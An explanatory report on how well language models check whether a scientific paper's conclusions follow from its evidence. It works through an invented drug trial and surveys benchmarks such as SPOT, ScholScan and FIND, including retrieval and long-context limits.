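# Can language models check whether a scientific paper's conclusions follow from its contents?

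## What it means for a conclusion to follow from a paper

Before a journal publishes a scientific paper, a few specialists usually read it and report on it. In this process, called peer review, they judge, among other things, whether the paper's conclusions follow from its evidence and arguments. Researchers now also give that job to large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and write answers to requests in ordinary language. In a typical test, researchers give a model a complete paper and ask it to list the paper's errors. This report calls a language model in this role, or a system built on one, a *checker*.

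A *claim* is a statement that the authors ask the reader to accept, together with the conditions under which they say it holds. In the claim "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults over 60", the age limit is one of those conditions. A *conclusion* is a main claim, the kind that authors put in the abstract or state as their principal theorem. *Support* is the data, arguments, proofs and assumptions that they offer as reasons for a claim. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026), a project that turns papers into searchable graphs, uses similar terms. It defines a claim as a proposition that serves as a premise or a conclusion, but records the conditions under which the claim holds in a separate entry called the "setting".

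### What is in a paper, and what a model receives

Most experimental papers have an abstract that summarizes the work, a methods section that describes what the researchers did, a results section that reports what they measured, and a discussion that interprets the results. Material that did not fit goes in appendices and supplementary files. In medicine, there is a checklist based on this structure for randomized trials, which assign treatments by chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to that checklist, goes through its 30 items, from the title to the trial's limitations. It also warns that studies comparing abstracts with the full articles found claims in the abstract that were missing from the body or inconsistent with it.

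A mathematics paper contains definitions, lemmas (intermediate results), theorems and proofs, which need not appear in the order of the reasoning. Park (2026) points out in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* that a calculation in an appendix may support a theorem in the main text, and that several results may reuse one construction.

Before a model reads a paper, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. When a user submits a PDF to one of Anthropic's Claude models, the system turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text with it. Anthropic's *PDF support* puts the text at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, so a 30-page paper takes 45,000 to 90,000 tokens before the images. Everything has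 to fit into the *context window*, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, including its answer. The window is one million tokens for current Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, so a paper is rarely too long to fit. According to the same page, accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, so a model may still read parts of the paper less reliably than others.

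Figures lose more detail than text does. The software shrinks large images, then divides them into small squares (Anthropic counts one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels). OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which makes 35,344 squares at full resolution. That is over the limit, and at the next setting down the system shrinks the image to 2,500 squares, about a fourteenth as many. A hairline error bar or a small axis label may be lost.

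Text extraction can also introduce errors that a model mistakes for the paper's own. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The papers averaged about 12,900 tokens and 17.5 images, and the models received the text and images interleaved. In pilot runs, the character-recognition software garbled some formulas and the models reported the garbling as mistakes in the papers, so the team had to correct the text page by page.

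### Four questions about one conclusion

People who ask whether a paper is right may be asking any of four questions. Does the claim appear in the paper? Is the paper consistent with itself? Does the conclusion follow, assuming the reported methods and data are true? Is the conclusion true?

An invented drug trial shows how much the answers can differ. Researchers randomly assign 100 patients to a new drug and 100 to a placebo (a dummy pill), and record who has improved after twelve weeks. In the drug group, 40 patients drop out and 36 of the remaining 60 improve. In the placebo group, 10 drop out and 36 of the remaining 90 improve. The researchers compare only the patients who finished, 60% against 40%, and write in the abstract that the drug raises the chance of improvement for all patients with the disease.

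Checking whether a claim appears in the paper requires searching the text and comparing wording, but not judging the evidence. The claim here appears in the abstract. A model that summarized the trial as showing a benefit for patients over 65 would fail this check, because the paper never mentions age.

The paper is consistent with itself. Sixty finishers and 40 dropouts make 100, as do 90 and 10. The percentages are correct, and the methods section states that only patients who finished were analyzed. If the abstract gave 30% for the placebo group and the table gave 40%, the claim would still be in the paper, but the paper would contradict itself. Real papers do contradict themselves. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for obesity and nutrition researchers, cites a trial of a ketogenic diet in 80 breast cancer patients. The trial's analysis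 was described as "intention-to-treat", which means that every participant is analyzed in the group they were randomly assigned to. The guide says this analysis was mislabeled and points to the trial's flow diagram, which shows how many participants remained at each stage.

The conclusion does not follow, even if every reported number is correct, because nobody knows how 50 of the 200 patients fared, and 40 of those 50 were on the drug. If the dropouts improved at the same rate as the finishers in their own group, the gap of 20 percentage points stands. If none of them improved, each group has 36 improved patients out of 100 and the gap is zero. The reported data are compatible with results ranging from 76% improved on the drug and 36% in the other group to 36% on the drug and 46% in the other group. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but the analysis loses that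 comparability by leaving out the dropouts. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for trial protocols, warns that leaving out participants who did not adhere to the protocol can compromise the randomization, particularly when their numbers and reasons differ between the groups.

We can't tell from the paper alone whether its conclusion is true. The drug may well work, and a later trial that followed every patient might find the full 20 points, in which case the authors were right, but for a poor reason. Suppose instead that they had followed all 200 patients, analyzed them properly and found a clear difference. Their conclusion would follow from what they reported, but it could still be false, because the difference arose by chance or someone invented the data. Or the authors may have looked at the results five times during the trial, each time ready to announce success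 at the usual 5% threshold. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that this raises the rate of false positives to about 19%. If the authors did not report the extra looks, a reader would need evidence from outside the paper to find out about them.

Campbell and colleagues ran a real trial similar to the invented one. They compared two diets in adults who did resistance training, one continuous and one with two days off each week. They concluded that the days off preserved fat-free mass, "dry" fat-free mass (which excludes body water) and resting metabolic rate. Of the 54 people measured at the start, 27 completed the trial as intended, and the analysis covered only those 27. Peos, Brown and colleagues (2020) re-examined the study in *Contrary to the Conclusions Stated in the Paper, Only Dry Fat-Free Mass* and found two separate problems.

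One problem was visible in the printed results. The original authors had compared the two diets directly and found a significant difference only in dry fat-free mass. For the other two outcomes, they had apparently seen a significant loss in one group and no significant loss in the other, and had treated this as a difference between the groups. According to Peos and colleagues, this shortcut can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% or more. The other problem was that the analysis left out participants who had dropped out. When they were included, on the assumption that they had not changed, the advantage in dry fat-free mass shrank from 1.7 kg to 0.9 kg but remained statistically significant. So only one part of the three-part conclusion was still supported, although this does not show that the diets are equal on the other two outcomes.

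Tests of checkers mostly cover the two middle questions. Son and colleagues, for instance, removed from their SPOT benchmark every error that a reader could detect only with another paper, an outside dataset or code. A good score on SPOT is therefore evidence that a checker can spot contradictions and gaps in support, but it doesn't show that the checker can tell whether the conclusions are true.

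### Support as a graph

One way to see what a conclusion rests on is to draw it. In the graphs that Park proposes, an arrow from one item to another means that the authors use the first as an input in justifying the second. *Sci-MMR* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning over figures, sorts the items into evidence, background knowledge from cited work, and claims, which build up to the final conclusion. For the drug trial, with D for data, A for assumptions and C for claims, the graph looks like this:

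```
D1  36 of 60 on the drug improved ----+
                                      +--> C1  finishers did better on the drug
D2  36 of 90 on placebo improved -----+    |


|
A1  chance made the groups alike ----------+--> C2  the drug helped the 200 in the trial
A2  dropouts fared like finishers ---------+    |


|
A3  other patients are like these --------------+--> C3  the drug helps all patients
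```

When several inputs meet at one arrow, the claim needs all of them. Without A2, C2 no longer follows, and neither does C3, which depends on C2. C1 still holds, since among the patients who finished, those on the drug did improve more often. The error is easy to miss partly because every figure in the results table is correct. A2 also appears nowhere in the paper, so a reader has to notice that the step from C1 to C2 requires it.

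Without A3, only C3 loses its support, which leaves a narrower claim about the 200 people in the trial. If D1 is wrong, for example because someone miscopied a count, nothing to its right is supported.

A graph can also include alternative routes to the same claim, which Park distinguishes from joint inputs. If the authors had reported a second analysis that counted all 200 patients under a different, defensible assumption and still found a gap, C2 could stand without A2. Trial statisticians run sensitivity analyses for this purpose, repeating the calculation under other assumptions to see whether the result holds. Here the obvious one, which counts every dropout as not improved, gives 36 against 36, so it doesn't provide a second route to C2.

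A few authors now publish such a graph. The cosmology paper *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) comes with a registry that lists each scientific claim with the figures, stored numbers and code behind it, and the other claims it depends on. For most papers, a checker would have to reconstruct this information from the prose, and two checkers may reconstruct it differently. Park aims for stable results across different models, but says that this still needs testing and that agreement between models would not make the argument valid.

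### Proofs and experiments fail differently

In a valid proof, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. This is called deductive support, and it doesn't come in degrees. For example, take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upward. It holds for the first forty values, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 times 41, so the claim is false. Forty successes in forty attempts would be an excellent result in a drug trial, but they don't prove a claim about every whole number.

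Proofs fail just as abruptly. A proof that divides even once by a quantity that might be zero does not establish its theorem, however sound the other steps are. The theorem may still be true, and someone may repair the step or find a way around it.

Experiments give inductive support, which makes a conclusion more credible but doesn't guarantee it. Among the finishers in the drug trial, the gap of 20 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 36 points, the range of effects compatible with the data. Its P value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the drug made no difference, is about 0.016. This is not the probability that the drug is useless, and the calculation leaves out the 50 dropouts. Inductive support can weaken by degrees, as it did in the diet trial, where half the effect disappeared.

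Adding a true premise to a valid proof cannot weaken it, so a reader can check a proof one step at a time, as long as each step comes with the right inputs. But an additional fact can weaken an experiment's support for its conclusion at any point. Suppose a supplementary table shows that 30 of the 40 dropouts in the drug group left because they were getting worse. The results section would not change, but the evidence for the drug would be much weaker. A reader checking an experiment therefore has to keep asking whether a sentence elsewhere changes how strongly the data support the conclusion.

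### Counting what a checker finds

To score a checker, researchers need papers whose errors they already know, because the authors later admitted them or the researchers planted them. The list of known errors is the *answer key*. *Recall* is the share of known errors that the checker finds. *Precision* is the share of the checker's reported errors that are real.

Suppose a paper has 10 known errors, and a checker returns 20 reports, 6 of which match different known errors. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The other 14 reports count as false alarms.

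Some of those 14 may be real errors that nobody had noticed. If specialists read them and confirm 4, precision rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%, although the checker's output is the same. Published precision figures therefore depend on how unmatched reports are judged. Son and colleagues treated their key as complete and scored every unmatched report as false, because their case studies suggested that further genuine errors were very unlikely. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, people reviewed all 316 reports that a checker had made on 60 papers and decided which were actual mistakes. The same study measured recall separately, using 90 errors that its authors had planted in versions of their own papers. Planted errors provide a known list to measure recall against, but they don't show whether the checker's other reports are correct. *How Well Does AI Peer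 Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors in ten psychology papers, notes that this makes recall measurable but not precision.

Models also give different answers when they read the same paper twice. *Pass@k* is the share of known errors that a checker finds at least once in k runs. In the example above, suppose the first run finds errors 1 to 6, the second finds 1 to 4, 7 and 8, and the third finds 1 to 5 and 9. Each run finds six of the ten errors, so recall and pass@1 are both 60%. The three runs together find nine, so pass@3 is 90%. Pass@2 is the average over the three possible pairs of runs, which find 8, 7 and 8 errors, so it is about 77%.

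False alarms also accumulate across runs. If each of three runs returns 14 unmatched reports that no other run returns, the pooled list has 51 entries, 9 of which match the key, and precision drops from 30% to 18%. If the runs all return the same 14, the pooled list has 23 entries and precision rises to 39%. We can't tell much from pass@k about how much a person still has to read unless we also know the length of the pooled list.

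Repeated attempts helped considerably on SPOT, where OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models that Son and colleagues tested in spring 2025, had a pass@1 of 18.4% and a pass@4 of 37.8%. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of over 50% without repeated attempts, but on only 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT, a kind on which o3 had also done better than its average. Even with repeated attempts, models can miss many errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two methods on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected them. After eight pooled runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several others per paper that matched none of the known ones.

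Recall and pass@k also weight every known error equally. If nine of the ten errors in the drug paper are misprinted units and the tenth is the unstated assumption about the dropouts, a checker that finds only the misprints has a recall of 90% but misses the only error that overturns the conclusion.

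## Finding the claim and the passages that bear on it

To notice the unstated assumption about the dropouts, a checker has to connect the abstract's claim about all patients, the sentence in the methods section that limits the analysis to patients who finished, and the diagram with the dropout counts. These parts are pages apart, and nothing marks them as related. The word "improvement" appears in the abstract, but the diagram may show only the numbers 40 and 10 beside the words "lost to follow-up".

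Authors also rarely repeat a claim in the same words. In a psychology paper, the abstract may give a finding in everyday language, the introduction a hypothesis about abstract concepts, and the results a test statistic with a P value. Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, studied 2,257 social and behavioral science papers. In each, experts had traced one finding from the abstract to a hypothesis and then to a statistical result. One example is a study of how people write about members of their own group and of other groups. The experts had linked the hypothesis to a result on *basic* mental states, which writers mentioned less often for outsiders (9.7% against 27.6%). A model instead returned the result on *complex* mental states (0.5% against 3.6%), which has similar wording and the same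 direction and type of test but belongs to a different claim.

The conditions of a claim can also change within a paper. One biology paper in a test described below defines a "promoter region", the stretch of DNA around the start of a gene, in three ways. The region extends 1,000 base pairs each way in the methods for one analysis, 500 in the methods for another, and 2,000 in the results, so the meaning of a claim about promoters depends on which definition applies.

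Other premises may not be in the text. One machine-learning paper in the same test describes tuning its system to minimize error on subjects S9 and S11 of a public dataset. By convention those two subjects are the test set, so the reported accuracy is too optimistic. A reader who doesn't know the convention won't notice the problem.

### Search and scan

Both papers are in ScholScan, a test that Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Not Search, but Scan*. They distinguish between search and scan tasks. In a *search*, the question specifies what to look for, such as "How many patients on the placebo dropped out?", and the model has to find the relevant passage. In a *scan*, the question is open-ended, such as "Is anything wrong with this trial?", so the model has to read everything and notice what does not fit.

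A retrieval program can do much of the searching. It cuts the paper into passages, ranks them by their resemblance to the question and gives the model the top few. The simplest programs count the words each passage shares with the question. Others convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

In a scan, the program has little to compare the passages with, because a flawed sentence resembles the request "find the errors" no more than a sound one does. Each of the three promoter definitions is also fine on its own, and a reader sees the problem only by comparing them. Some errors are omissions, as in another ScholScan paper, where an algorithm runs for T′ rounds but the value of T′ never appears. A reader has to go through the whole paper to confirm that it is missing.

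Checking a conclusion requires both searching for specific passages and scanning the whole paper. A checker can use the conclusion to search for the passages meant to support it, but a passage that undermines the conclusion may not mention it. In the drug trial, a search for "improved" finds the table in which the drug looks good, but only a scan finds the dropouts.

### How models did on ScholScan

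ScholScan has 1,800 questions about 715 papers in 13 fields of natural science, taken from the machine-learning conference ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted some of the errors by changing a few words in several distant places in an accepted paper, so that each place still read naturally. Reviewers had pointed out others in papers that ICLR rejected. In a further group, the paper misrepresents one that it cites, and the model receives both. Ten specialists discarded 1,700 of the 3,500 candidate questions and revised 1,541 of those they kept.

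A typical question is "Assess the Methods section for Data Handling & Preprocessing issues." Such questions often indicate roughly where to look and for what kind of error, which makes the task easier than searching the whole paper for any kind of error. The specialists removed stronger hints, such as a draft question's mention of "dimensional mismatches" in a named model, which nearly gave the answer away.

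Scores run from 0 to 100, and a model gets 0 if it misses the target error. If it finds the error, its score depends on how well it cites the relevant passages, how closely its reasoning matches the reference explanation, and how many other errors it reports, whether or not those are real. Suppose a model finds the error, cites two of the three relevant passages and no others, and completes two of the three reasoning steps. It gets 60 points if it reports no other errors, 48 if it reports two, and 9 if it reports four. The percentage of errors that a model detects is therefore at least as high as its average score and may be much higher.

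Li and colleagues tested 15 models. Each model received the papers as plain text, as page images, or in both forms in separate tests. The table shows the best model for each form.

| Error type | What is wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | GPT-5, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question and definitions | A central term has no clear or consistent definition | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Design and identifiability | The design cannot isolate the effect | 34.2 | 9.7 |
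| Sampling and generalizability | The sample does not justify the claim about a population | 44.3 | 28.2 |
| Measurement | The measure does not capture what it should | 27.6 | 14.6 |
| Data handling | Processing introduces bias, as when test data leak into tuning | 56.6 | 26.6 |
| Computation and formulae | Wrong arithmetic or units, undefined symbols | 10.3 | 13.8 |
| Inference and conclusions | The interpretation goes beyond the data | 28.8 | 25.3 |
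| References | Statements about one quantity, or about a cited paper, conflict | 35.6 | 25.3 |
| Language | Unclear or shifting terms change the meaning | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| **Average** | | **30.3** | **19.2** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had also drafted the questions, which may have helped it. With text, GPT-5 averaged 22.5, Grok 4 20.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 only 5.7. Most models did worse with images, but GPT-5 scored 13.8 on computation errors with images and 4.7 with text, probably because the character-recognition software had damaged the formulas. The models date from 2025, so we can't tell from these scores how well the strongest current models scan.

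With all but one retrieval method, models scored lower than when they read the whole paper. Qwen3, an open model, scored 17.4 with the whole text, 16.7 with retrieval by shared words, and between 6.8 and 16.6 with three embedding methods. The best of these four methods found only 48% of the relevant passages among its top five. For page images, the baseline was another open model, Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 7.0 with the whole paper and about 1 with three of the four retrieval methods. The exception was VRAG-RL, a system trained to alternate between looking up images and reasoning about them, which scored 10.9.

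Qwen3's score rose to 24.5 when the team gave it exactly the right passages. Finding the passages was therefore part of its difficulty, but it still missed most of the points once it had them. Llama 4 Maverick's score did not improve with the right passages and was 6.5.

### From the abstract to the whole paper

The simplest way to supply evidence is to give the model only the abstract. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on citations. Given a sentence and the abstract of the paper it cites, a model decides whether the abstract supports the sentence, contradicts it or contains too little information. This is a search, because the sentence specifies what to look for. On 565 cases, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the sentences that the abstract did support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, answering "supported" for 34% of the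 sentences on which the abstract had too little information.

Sadeghi and colleagues built a system that makes use of GPT-5.4's caution. GPT-5.4 first reads the abstract and gives a verdict if it can. If it answers "not enough information", the system fetches the full paper, retrieves the two passages most similar to the sentence being checked, and passes them to GPT-4 for a final decision. The system labeled 86.7% of the test cases correctly, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4 and 74.4% for GPT-5.4 with abstracts alone. GPT-5.4 gave a verdict from the abstract in 61 of the 91 cases, and 57 of those verdicts were correct. Of the 30 cases passed to GPT-4, 13 received a correct verdict, 9 were correctly left undecided, and 8 were labeled incorrectly.

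The test is small, and the 4.5-point lead over GPT-4 amounts to about four cases. The dataset also pairs each sentence with an abstract, so a verdict based on the full text could be right about the paper and still be marked wrong.

A checker of conclusions should read past the abstract, because the abstract is where the authors state the conclusion, and it can't serve as its own evidence. A checker that read only the abstract of the drug trial would have no basis for flagging the conclusion.

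Koneru and colleagues compared giving a model retrieved passages with giving it the whole paper. They gave the model a finding from the abstract and asked it first for the corresponding hypothesis in the body, then for the statistical result behind it. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The table gives averages over four models: Llama 3.2, gpt-oss, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

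| What the model received | Hypothesis (F1) | Statistical result (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 5 retrieved passages | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 10 retrieved passages | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 20 retrieved passages | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 passages from a specially trained retriever, reordered by a language model | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Only the right paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

On average, the models did better on the hypothesis with every form of retrieval than with the whole paper. The whole paper contains everything that retrieval could have found, so the models must have had trouble picking out the right statement from many similar ones. The statistical results were harder, and the models reached only 0.52 even when given the right paragraph. This may be partly because the team had removed all tables and figures, where authors often put such results. The answer key also has only one claim per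 paper, so a model that returned another genuine hypothesis got no credit.

In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the statistical results with the whole paper (0.35) than with any kind of retrieval (at most 0.30). Retrieval can leave out the paragraph that matters, and for a model that handles long texts well, this may outweigh the benefit of a shorter input. The averages come from small or older models and may not hold for stronger ones.

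*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for single claims. Models had to decide whether a paper supported a claim fully, partly or not at all, or did not contain enough information to tell. On the 500 claims taken from the papers themselves, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 86.6% of the time with the whole paper, 90.4% with the best retrieval method and 98.8% with only the paragraph the claim came from. GPT-5-mini scored 79.2%, 85.6% and 95.8%, respectively. All five models in the study did better with retrieved passages than with the whole paper.

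These figures look better than they are, for two reasons. First, all 500 claims are true to the paper, so a model that tends to answer "supported" does well without much checking. Second, even the best retriever's ten passages missed the section a claim came from in nearly half of the cases, but the models may often have found the claim repeated elsewhere in the paper, which was enough for this test. A checker that has to find the one sentence that contradicts a conclusion can't rely on that sentence being repeated.

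The models did much worse on the other 800 claims, which came from peer reviews. When the answer key was based on the manuscript, o4-mini was right 44.2% of the time with the whole paper and 51.4% with retrieved passages. Reviewers mix fact with opinion, and some of their claims are about things missing from the paper. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues point out that no passage in a paper can confirm that "no ablation is reported" (an ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed). A retriever will still return ten passages, but they don't show the model what the rest of the paper contains.

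Retrieval cut the average input from about 21,100 tokens per claim to about 2,200, but whole papers are no longer expensive to read. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, costs $8 per million input tokens according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, so 21,100 tokens cost about 17 cents. The same page lists a 98% discount for cached input, which makes further claims far cheaper to check against the same paper.

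Retrieval is useful when the claim to check has already been identified and the evidence is in a few places. It works poorly for finding what is wrong with a paper, because the model needs the whole text for that.

### Text that fits and text that gets used

A model may not use all of a paper even when the paper fits into its context window. Mai and Attia (2025) built *HELM Long Context*, a public ranking of models on long inputs, because a model that accepts a long text may still handle it poorly.

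In the best-known study, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a set of documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied its position. The models used that document less reliably when it was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end, an effect that became known as "lost in the middle". *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalyzed some of the data and found that, for one model, the document's position mattered more than whether there were 10, 20 or 30 documents. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) rejects the conclusion, drawn by some people, that a long input can be shortened by cutting the middle, because text that a model uses less reliably may still contain the answer. The middle of a scientific paper usually contains the methods and results.

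The problem is smaller in newer models but remains. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy on a school mathematics problem placed in the middle or at the end of other text. When that text was similar problems with worked solutions, 64,000 tokens in all, the older MiMo-v2-Flash was 88 percentage points less accurate in the middle than at the end. The drop for its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, was 32 points. Three other models released in 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) stayed within 4 points of their accuracy at the end.

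When the target problem was surrounded by similar problems without solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points. Scores fell even at 8,000 tokens, which is shorter than most papers, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropping from 100% to 68%. When the target was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. These models had often solved the wrong problem, much as the model in the psychology example had returned the wrong result. A results section contains many similar comparisons, so a model could easily make the same mistake there.

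The experiment is a harder test than paper checking in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues moved the task itself into the middle, whereas a person checking a paper normally puts the instructions before or after it. The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a test on long documents in several languages, accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle. Most models did best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence, apparently because they relied on overlapping words and simple connectors.

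A longer input can make a model less accurate even when it can find the right text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they checked that the model could still find the facts by asking it to recite them and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B did so perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the essays with blank space, and when they blocked the model from attending to the filler.

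Larger models' scores generally fell less, but not in every case. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on the multiple-choice problems. Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 6 points on the mathematics and 68 on the multiple-choice problems.

Both teams found partial remedies. Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect of position by repeating the task at the end of an 8,000-token input, which brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. Moving text didn't remove the effect of length, since Du and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy when they placed the evidence directly before the question. A shorter input did help. They had GPT-4o copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from that text, which raised its score on a standard long-input test by up to 4%. A checker could likewise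 read the whole paper once to find the passages that bear on a conclusion, then judge the conclusion from those passages in a new, shorter input. Neither team tried this on scientific papers, and both did their work before Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so we don't know how much such a model would still gain from it.

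## Checking a claim against evidence spread over several sections

A checker that has found the right passages still has to compare them. The comparisons vary, but some come up in almost every paper. A term has to keep its meaning. If the methods section defines improvement as a ten-point drop on a symptom scale and the results table uses a five-point drop, the table does not measure what the abstract reports. A result has to be read with the method that produced it, since 60% of the patients who finished can be only 36% of those who started on the drug. The prose has to match the tables, which it doesn't if all three outcomes are described as improved and the table shows that one got worse. The claim also must not go beyond the data, so a paper on a twelve-week trial should not promise lasting relief.

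Figures have to match their captions too. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-page manuscript with a diagram of three setups. According to the caption, the third setup takes text as its input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. No sentence in the manuscript mentions the conflict, so a checker that receives only the text can't find it. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers noticed in 353 ICLR papers. The most common kinds are conflicts between a figure and the text and conflicts within a single figure.

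### Four relations between a claim and its evidence

A claim has *full support* if the paper gives adequate reasons for every part of it, as strongly and as broadly as the authors word it. It has *partial support* if this is true of some parts only. An *overstatement* points in the same direction as the evidence but is stronger or broader. In a *contradiction*, the claim and the evidence can't both be right. Here is an example of each from the drug trial:

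| Relation | Claim | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | Among patients who finished, a larger share improved on the drug than on the placebo. | 36 of 60 against 36 of 90 |
| Partial support | Patients who finished improved more often on the drug and slept better. | The same counts, but nobody measured sleep |
| Overstatement | The drug raises the chance of improvement for all patients with the disease. | Results for finishers only |
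| Contradiction | Patients on the drug were more likely to finish the trial. | 60 of 100 finished on the drug, 90 of 100 on the placebo |

The categories overlap, since the claim about sleep also goes beyond the evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats overstatement as a matter of degree and calls a claim "partially overstated" when some of its components have support and others go too far. Eight language models scored claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Two evaluators with PhD-level training independently rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed with the models' scores at 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for sorting claims roughly, though 30 is a small sample.

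The scoring guide in *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) lists several kinds of overstatement, including turning an association into a cause, generalizing beyond what the researchers tested, and ignoring important negative results. A checker can sometimes catch an overstatement by comparing how strongly a paper states the same claim in different sections. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly articles stated their main result in each section. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion, so the discussion is a good place to look for the more careful version.

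Many tests allow only two verdicts, so cases in between have to be assigned to one of them. *SciLens* (2026) has a model split a claim into "atoms", small statements to check one at a time. The claim counts as supported only if every central atom follows from the table or figure. The verdict is "refuted" whether the evidence contradicts a central atom or just doesn't include it. Under this rule, the claim about sleep and the claim about finishing the trial get the same label, even though deleting "and slept better" would fix the first, while the second would have to be withdrawn.

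### The acid-concentration example

A model that combines two passages can also report a contradiction that isn't there. In 2025, Son and colleagues had an expert review the errors that o3 had reported in one of the SPOT papers, which described using triflic acid to make porous crystalline materials called covalent organic frameworks. o3 reported that the paper gave the optimal acid concentration as 0.006–0.016 M (moles per liter) but used 0.2 M in all its syntheses. It called this an internal inconsistency that invalidated the claimed optimum.

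Both figures are correct. The range is the concentration of acid in the final reaction mixture, and 0.2 M is the concentration of the acid solution before the chemists add it to that mixture. Adding it to other liquids spreads the same amount of acid over a larger volume:

final concentration = 0.2 M × (volume of acid solution ÷ total volume)

The 0.2 M acid solution has to make up 0.006 ÷ 0.2 = 3% of the total volume to give 0.006 M, and 0.016 ÷ 0.2 = 8% to give 0.016 M. If the chemists put 0.05 ml of acid solution into a mixture with a total volume of 1 ml, the final concentration is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 M, well inside the optimal range.

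If the acid solution had made up half of the mixture, the final concentration would have been 0.1 M, six times the upper limit, and o3 would have been right to object. The two numbers it quoted therefore aren't enough to show whether its objection is correct. A checker also needs the volumes, and must first notice that it needs them. According to Son and colleagues, the paper mentions the final mixture's concentration only once and never shows the calculation, which probably explains why o3 missed the connection.

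Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake on the same paper. It reported a contradiction in the paper's labels for one compound's X-ray peaks, but it had taken one of the two sets of labels from the description of a different compound. In both cases the model compared two statements without checking that they were about the same thing. A checker could guard against this by recording which substance and which stage of the procedure each number belongs to. These records would also help it find real conflicts hidden by different units or names.

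### Inconsistencies in long documents

Contradictions are easy to miss in a long text. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIND, a test of how many of them models find. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 500 documents, 375 of which are used for testing. Each example took an average of two hours to create, annotate and review. The documents are financial filings, economic reports and non-fiction books, with a median length of 35,000 tokens.

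Some of the planted inconsistencies are numerical. In one school enrollment table, the rows for 2019–2020 add up to 5,208 pupils, but the stated total is 5,155. Others require knowledge of the field to spot, as when a filing lists revenue expected more than a year later under short-term liabilities. Still others are structural, such as a paragraph about part-time work that refers readers to a table on a different subject.

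The models had to list every inconsistency they could find, quote the conflicting passages and explain the conflict. They got credit if the list included the planted one. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies, the best result of the eleven models in the paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. Kensho, the company where most of the team works, added results for newer models in an update, *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). GPT-5.5 did best of these, with 76%.

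| Documents | Average length (tokens) | gpt-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
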